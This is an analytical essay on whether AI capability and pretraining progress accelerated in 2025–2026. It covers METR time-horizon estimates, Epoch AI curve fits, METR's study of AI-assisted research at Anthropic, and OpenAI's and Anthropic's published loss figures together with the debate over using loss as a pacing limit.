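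So far the two scales have moved together. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to about five ECI points. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a horizon 16 times as long. Because the scales are correlated, an acceleration in both is weaker evidence than an acceleration in two unrelated measures would be.

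### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, with *t* as the time since the first result.

| Curve | Equation or rule |
|---|---|
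| Single straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Bend kept only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra constants |
| Slight upward curve | a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t), which becomes infinite at t0 |

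Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast later results. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured its error on models released over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of frequent releases can look like faster progress. For example, one version used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases of three companies. Epoch AI also dropped results one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

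The reasoning split gave the best forecasts for ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and then improved roughly two to three times as fast, which is both a jump and a break towards faster improvement. Several of the upward curves forecast nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress now follows a steeper straight line or is still speeding up.

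Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast them best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test might have missed a break.

The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. It also notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computation when answering, and had them produce reasoning text.

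All of these are changes of method, so reasoning models belong on a new scaling curve. Their higher starting level is consistent with one large improvement. Their steeper slope could mean that the new curve is steeper, or that developers were moving along it faster because they had only begun to spend on reinforcement learning. We could distinguish these two explanations only with a scaling ladder of reasoning models.

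### Doubling times, and how firm they are

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace might have risen to a doubling every three to five months in 2024, but that was based on only six models. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks to its collection and removed flawed ones. Using the revised collection, it estimated that the recent doubling time was about four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

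*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several leading models. The doubling times in the last column are calculated from these horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
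| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The apparent further acceleration in the last row is uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at 5 hours, which is slower than the original trend, and about six weeks at 66 hours. No task in the collection takes a person more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the tasks put little upper limit on the estimate.

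Barry's analysis shows how much the figure depends on choices unrelated to long tasks. When he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and extended it toward longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

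The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably take less time than recorded, because the worker was slow or the estimate was too high, and this inflates the scores of models that solve them. A rough correction reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but barely changes GPT-5's. The doubling time between the two models then rises from 3.0 to 4.5 months, and the acceleration after GPT-5 disappears. The earlier drop in doubling time, from more than six months to about four, remains.

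Most of Barry's alternatives fall within METR's wide confidence intervals, and he considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them. Forecasts are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four plausible curves fit the results about equally well but diverge sharply in the future. Results from before 2023, going back to GPT-2, seem to best fit a straight line or a slight upward curve.

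### Compute as an explanation of the time horizon

Training compute has also grown exponentially, which may explain the growth in the time horizon. Suppose the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a doubling of the horizon every seven months implies that γ is 0.44. A doubling every four months would require effective compute to grow about 114-fold a year with γ unchanged, or γ to rise to 0.77 at the same compute growth. Only a rise in γ would be a break in the relation between compute and capability.

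Two quantities that both grow exponentially will always appear to be related in this way, whether or not one drives the other. A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test. Suppose growth fell from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to 5.7 months. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute, the doubling time would be eight months. Forecasters who extend the line assume that neither slowdown will happen.

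How developers divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also matters. A developer that spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase that 1% a hundredfold while only doubling its total spending. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the early 2026 revision, predicted that the trend would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If four-month doublings lasted for two years and seven-month doublings then resumed, the apparent break would have been a jump spread over two years, after which the time horizon would stay 18 months ahead of the old trend.

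### METR's study inside Anthropic

No slowdown had appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR had scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, for models including three unreleased ones stronger than any on public sale.

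METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on the other evidence as well, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Without the unreleased models, as thezvi observes, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement.

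METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If that is right, and the scaling curve has not changed, algorithms and data must be improving much faster than before. If AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, then efficiency would have to grow 45-fold a year to double the rate of progress without faster growth in compute.

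Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows the same reasoning with somewhat different assumptions. She estimates that the growth rate of efficiency would have to be two to three times as high. If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments contribute equally to new algorithms, output depends on the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. She arrives at about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and METR calls such reports challenging to interpret. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

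METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that covers AI risk. Public evidence for that figure is limited. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, and the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, under supervision, rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. METR (2026) had noted in July that attributing faster progress to AI also requires an estimate of what everything else contributed. METR saw unpublished data on those other inputs at Anthropic.

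Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

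The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the 1.9 figure because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If the fit allows for a jump at Mythos, the slope since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That may be true, but it doesn't refute Ord's reading of the public evidence.

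Economists disagree about METR's result. Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to undermine it, but became convinced of it. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without enlarging its training runs any faster.

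### One speed-up for each company

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous AI writer, offers a different explanation. The slope of the overall ECI frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the models by company, only OpenAI's, which dominated the frontier at the time, had started improving faster. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and that break is visible in ordinary ECI scores without any internal data.

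Each company seems to have had a single twofold speed-up. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning models, we might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. In 2024, nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still too weak. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up, about a year later, should not also come from the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning.

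METR's account partly allows for this, since it says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. According to 80,000 Hours, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. OpenAI's steeper slope weakens that argument, because it began without much help from AI and also seems to have lasted. Ruling out growth in total training compute doesn't settle the question either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

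The public data behind nostalgebraist's comparison are sparse and noisy, however. Anthropic was also selling reasoning models well before October 2025, so the explanation requires a large change in how much reinforcement learning it did, not merely its first use. These observations would help to decide between the two accounts:

| Observation | If large-scale reinforcement learning came late | If AI help with research is the main cause |
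|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning, by month | Rises steeply around October 2025 | No steep rise needed |
| Loss of its models before reinforcement learning | Keeps falling at the old rate | Falls faster |
| OpenAI's capability scores as its coding agents improve | No second break | A second break |
| Anthropic's progress over the next year | Steady, or slower as the gains run out | Faster still as the models improve |

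METR has seen the data for at least part of the first two rows, but Anthropic has not published that data. The last two rows require only time and public scores. An experiment would be better than any of these: a developer could withhold its newest models from a random half of its research projects for several months and compare how much compute each half's discoveries save. No company has an obvious commercial reason to do this.

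### Benchmarks and real work

Naam mainly objects that these trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Google and OpenAI have published success rates for AI on work inside the two companies. From these rates, Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons Naam projects from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long.

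A constant gap would not affect the slope. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so performance on real work would trail the benchmark trend by about 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

METR had anticipated part of the gap. Its task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist who knows the problem might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. Converting ECI scores into horizons could account for some of the rest, since Naam compares real work with projected horizons rather than ones METR measured.

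Whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to those four percentages, using the midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. This doubling every five months is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data, but they suggest that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. So Naam's conclusion is sound for work that needs reliability but too pessimistic where a person can check the result and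 discard failures.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer scores them all, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR points out that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations.

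METR responded to both weaknesses in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original collection, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgement. They designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AECI's doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence of how fast models are improving at choosing what to research.

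## Loss figures published by the laboratories

Capability scores measure finished products, so they combine the effects of pretraining with those of every later stage. The pretraining loss of the largest models would be better evidence about the scaling curve, but their developers published very few loss figures until November 2026. Outsiders relied on leaks and product releases, which in late 2024 suggested that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains.

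### The reported slowdown

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from late 2024, relays what anonymous staff told reporters about Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4. They said Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. People at Google and Anthropic also described disappointing results from their next large models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many people, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from Transformer, a news site about AI.

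An unbroken scaling curve would also have produced a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer, while GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Toby Ord. With the corrected Hoffmann exponent, a hundredfold increase removes 56% of the reducible loss. A further tenfold increase removes a third of what is left, or 15% of the original amount. The later improvement should therefore be about a quarter the size of the earlier one.

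It is also unsurprising that Orion needed a quarter of its training to match GPT-4. A quarter of a training run with ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, but a model in mid-training usually does worse than a finished model that used the same compute, because its learning rate is still high.

Some of the leaks may also have been wrong. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes this claim and explains why a company might make that choice. Large models cost more to run, and Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus but $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a developer can move most of a large model's ability into a cheaper one, it has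 little reason to sell the large one, so a large model's absence from the market is poor evidence that it failed.

### Which part of scaling had slowed

Ord distinguishes three things that people conflate when they say scaling has slowed. The first is the scaling law, the relation between compute and loss, which he thinks may well still hold, perhaps without even a kink. The second is the growth of training compute, which he estimates fell from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold for frontier models. The third is the practical value of scaling, meaning how much more useful a model becomes with each tenfold increase in scale. Ord thinks this fell too, possibly because models had already trained on all the books and had only text like Reddit comments left to add.

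The evidence is strongest for the fall in compute growth. According to Ord, OpenAI's leading model nearly three years after GPT-4 had used only about twice as much training compute. GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes the slowdown partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations, the next step on the old trend, would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Meanwhile, training models to reason gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

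It is harder to say whether the practical value of scaling fell. You believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than its rivals. Both comparisons are between companies with different methods, so they don't isolate the effect of size. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI staff found a more specific problem with Orion. Pretraining it partly on synthetic data had made it too much like the older models.

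None of this tests the scaling law. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that the law would become false only if the relation between loss and compute changed. A developer running short of compute, or even of text, does not disprove it. Someone needed to publish the losses to show whether the relation had changed.

### OpenAI's series

OpenAI published loss figures on 22 November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model and gives each model's log-perplexity on a fixed collection of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki chose log-perplexity on code because OpenAI relies on that figure most. The series omits GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

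The post states only a few values. The values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply. The last column of the table gives each loss as a perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
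| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

Microsoft's figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said MAI-2 Base was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-4.5 clearly had the lowest loss of its time, meaning that it predicted text better than its predecessors, though it disappointed people in other ways. OpenAI then went back to base models with higher losses. Losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3, as thezvi notes, but GPT-5.5 only got back to about the level of GPT-4.5.

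### A sevenfold acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the series against release dates and fits two straight segments. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.876 to 0.76 takes about nine months at the later rate and would have taken more than five years at the earlier one.

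The loss fell unevenly over the early segment. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the first 0.08 of the fall took at most about 15 months, which is at least three times the fitted rate. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss then barely changed for most of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The series therefore has a fast stretch, a long flat one and another fast one, and the figure of 0.022 averages the first two.

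Reuse of base models also makes the flat stretch look better established than it is. If a company sells several products built on the same base, a plot by release date shows a row of points at the same height that all come from one pretraining run. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, for example, so those two points on the graph come from the same run.

One could instead track the lowest loss reached by any OpenAI model to date. That figure fell from GPT-3.5's 0.99 in 2022 to GPT-4.5's 0.876, still the lowest in early 2026, or by roughly 0.03 to 0.035 a year. The later slope of 0.156 would then be about five times as steep. It would probably also be lower than 0.156, because the steep stretch would start from GPT-4.5's level. The acceleration is still large after this correction, but the factor of seven depends on which models one counts.

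Measuring progress in units of loss requires a correction in the other direction. When effective compute grows by a steady factor each year, an ordinary scaling curve predicts smaller falls in loss each year, because the reducible loss shrinks by the same share each time. An equal fall in loss therefore takes a larger increase in effective compute later in the series. With an exponent of 0.05 and a floor of either 0 or 0.5, the logarithm of effective compute would have had to grow eight or nine times as fast after the break as before it.

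### A series without a size axis

OpenAI published losses and dates, but not the parameters, training tokens or compute of each model. In the earlier formula, f(C × A), the series gives the value of *f* at each date but not *C* or *A*. It can therefore show a break in the trend over time but not in the scaling curve.

The missing axis hides the cause of a fall in loss, as an invented case shows. Suppose the loss floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5. A fall from 0.876 to 0.76 could then come from a 1,600-fold increase in effective compute along an unchanged curve with an exponent of 0.05, or from a hundredfold increase if the exponent had risen to 0.08. The published figures would be the same in both cases, but only the second is a break in the scaling curve.

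Nor can we assume an unchanged curve and work out how much effective compute the fall required. The effective compute needed is

((0.876 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/α),

where *E* is the floor and α the exponent. With α at 0.05 and no floor, the ratio in the bracket is 1.153. Raised to the power 20, it gives 17. With a floor of 0.5, the ratio is 0.376/0.26, or 1.446, which gives 1,600. OpenAI doesn't know the floor, and it has not published an exponent for its code. The table covers a range of both.

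| Exponent | Floor 0 | Floor 0.3 | Floor 0.5 | Floor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 | 90 | 1,600 | 54,000 |
| 0.10 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 40 | 230 |
| 0.18 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 21 |

The bottom row uses the exponent from the corrected Hoffmann fit, and the top row is close to what Kaplan's team found in 2020. Kaplan's value came from a formula without a floor, so the top right corner may combine incompatible assumptions. Even without that corner, the answer ranges from a doubling, which a developer could buy in a few months, to a more than thousandfold increase.

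If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.876 implies an exponent of only 0.017, assuming the loss has no floor. With that exponent, the further fall to 0.76 would take several thousand times GPT-4.5's compute, and a floor would raise that figure. An increase of that size in under two years is hard to believe, so GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 probably do not lie on one curve with the newer models.

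A change in tokenization may account for part of the discrepancy. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If, hypothetically, the new method split the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per old token would be 0.938 per new token. The step to GPT-4.5 would then be almost twice as large, and the estimate would fall from several thousand to little more than a hundred. The estimate is very unreliable if a 3% correction can change it that much.

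OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from a scaling ladder, a series of much smaller training runs, and presumably still makes such predictions. If it disclosed whether each later model's loss matched its prediction, readers could tell whether the fall in 2026 followed known scaling curves or departed from them. OpenAI could disclose this without revealing the size of any model.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

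OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Both main causes are consistent with an unchanged scaling curve, since investment raises *C* and research raises *A*. But the company was doing both throughout the flat years, so they don't explain why the loss began to fall quickly in early 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, offers a reason for the timing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, according to gw, and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its last models had used. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders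 usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, which leaves time for a few overlapping steps up in size. On this account, the graph shows a backlog clearing. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out.

The size of the fall is consistent with this. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, two years of delayed progress would multiply it by 225. That is enough, or almost enough, to account for every entry in the table except 1,600 and 54,000. The slow stretch also fits. At a loss of about 0.9, with an exponent of 0.05 and a floor of 0.5, a fall of 0.022 a year implies that effective compute was growing only threefold a year. A higher exponent or a lower floor would imply even slower growth. Compared with the usual estimates for the industry, the years before 2026 look at least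 as abnormal as what followed.

OpenAI may have had better methods in those years. A developer can use an efficiency gain to lower the loss, or to train a smaller model that has the same loss and costs less to run. Patel and Han (2026), whose experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* separated data from training recipes, write that frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as Hoffmann recommended, because small models are cheaper to use.

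That choice raises the loss. In a simplified Hoffmann equation where both exponents are 0.36, a model with 100 times the recommended ratio of text to parameters has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text for the same compute, and its reducible loss is about 36% higher than the best achievable. If the floor is 0.5, a developer that returned from this ratio to the best one would lower its loss from 0.90 to about 0.79 without more compute or new ideas. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but its losses in 2026 could reflect a decision to build larger models again as well as any progress in how to build them.

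AI-assisted research is the explanation that matters most for sudden progress, because better models could help researchers build still better ones. In a summary quoted by thezvi, Boaz Barak of OpenAI says that clever ideas lower the loss, and that models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

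This could plausibly happen through better data. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better recipes. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. An agent can filter the text one way, train a small model, measure the result and try again.

But the accounts differ for the two companies for which there is evidence. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use could explain about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, while OpenAI attributes the smaller part of its acceleration to automation. METR was looking at progress in general, whereas OpenAI was looking at pretraining loss. OpenAI knows what its researchers did, though a company that wants to show it is in control has some reason to play down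 automation. Its account seems more likely for the first months of the acceleration, because models that finished training in early 2026 depended on research from 2025 and before, when AI agents could do much less of the work.

If a backlog is the main cause of the fast pace, it will run out, and the loss should soon return to falling at a rate that spending and ordinary research can support. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast pace should last or increase, and other developers' losses should start to fall faster as their agents improve. Nine months of data from one company are not enough to tell which is right, particularly as AI assistance could replace a backlog as the main cause without any visible change in slope.

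### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how the loss was measured. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits to holding out only a small amount of data. A small test set makes each model's loss uncertain, but it affects the differences between models less, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to have produced a fall of more than 0.1.

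The change of tokens is a more plausible explanation for part of the effect. If the new tokens are longer, the figures understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which makes progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerates the contrast with what came next. The change cannot explain the steep stretch itself unless OpenAI changed its tokens again, because GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026 all came after the switch.

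Testing on code could also steepen the curve. AI developers now care a lot about programming, and a model trained on a larger share of code will get better at predicting code even if it doesn't improve on other text. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a gradual rise in the share of code could affect the newer models too. Publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would show how much of the acceleration is specific to code.

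Microsoft's result makes it less likely that OpenAI's models reached low losses only because parts of the company's codebase had leaked into their training data. If that were the reason, an outside company's model should have done much worse on the same test, but MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's own model of the time. This check doesn't cover the fall from there to 0.76, and Microsoft is not a complete outsider, as it has long had unusual access to OpenAI's work.

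### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Anthropic had not released its pretraining losses when METR published its study of the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, released them on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. The levels of the two curves are weak evidence of which company is ahead, because developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data.

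Kaplan was replying to Pachocki's post, which proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to relying on it for a limit because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the base model's loss.

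IT之家 reports the comparison he drew with AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, but the score rose by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, with a smaller rise in score, from 130 to 133 to 140. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

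The table also contains evidence for Pachocki's side. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both conventional chat models, without the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 received, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. So loss seems to predict ability among models with similar later training, but not when that training differs. A forecaster using a loss curve therefore also needs to know what developers will do after pretraining.

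This gap between loss and ability might not keep widening. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's results for its reasoning models and found that a gain that takes 100 times as much compute when the model is answering typically takes 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical at first because developers had started with almost no compute in reinforcement learning, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. If he is right, the large gains at constant loss between 2024 and 2026 were partly a one-off, and pretraining will matter more again.

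Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Transformer's figures imply about 10^25 for GPT-4, a 2023 model, so most of the 2026 models used less than ten times its training compute. Anthropic's improvement must have come largely from better methods and data. A graph of capability against compute would show the newer models far above the old curve, and a careless reader could mistake that gap for a break in the curve.

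A formal limit would make future loss figures harder to interpret. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers would want both high loss and high capability, and could get them by spending more on reinforcement learning. The loss curve would then flatten because of the rule, even though abilities might be rising quickly. Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and external auditors inside the companies.

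### What a given loss buys

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities appear mainly through falling loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 have transformed cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, major results began to come one after another.

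In response to the graph, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. Pachocki had conceded much the same in the post, writing that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would come at these losses. This matters for the argument from smooth curves because even someone who had perfectly forecast the loss in 2026 would not have known that 0.76 was enough to solve famous open problems.

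It is less clear whether the lower loss caused the change in mathematics. thezvi objects that everything about the models was improving at once, so loss and mathematical ability would be correlated even if one did not cause the other. The change may also look more abrupt than it was because OpenAI describes an upgrade from one model to another. If the company tested nothing in between, a skill that rose steadily as loss fell would still seem to arrive suddenly. OpenAI could check this by giving the same problems to base models with losses between 0.82 and 0.76, all trained with the same reinforcement learning. The results would also help with the wider dispute over emergent abilities, because researchers have rarely been able to vary the loss of such strong models while holding the rest of the training fixed.

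Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them. If the loss fell from 0.76 at the rate seen since February 2026, OpenAI would enter that range in about five months and leave it in six. At the rate of the preceding years, reaching that range would take about three years.
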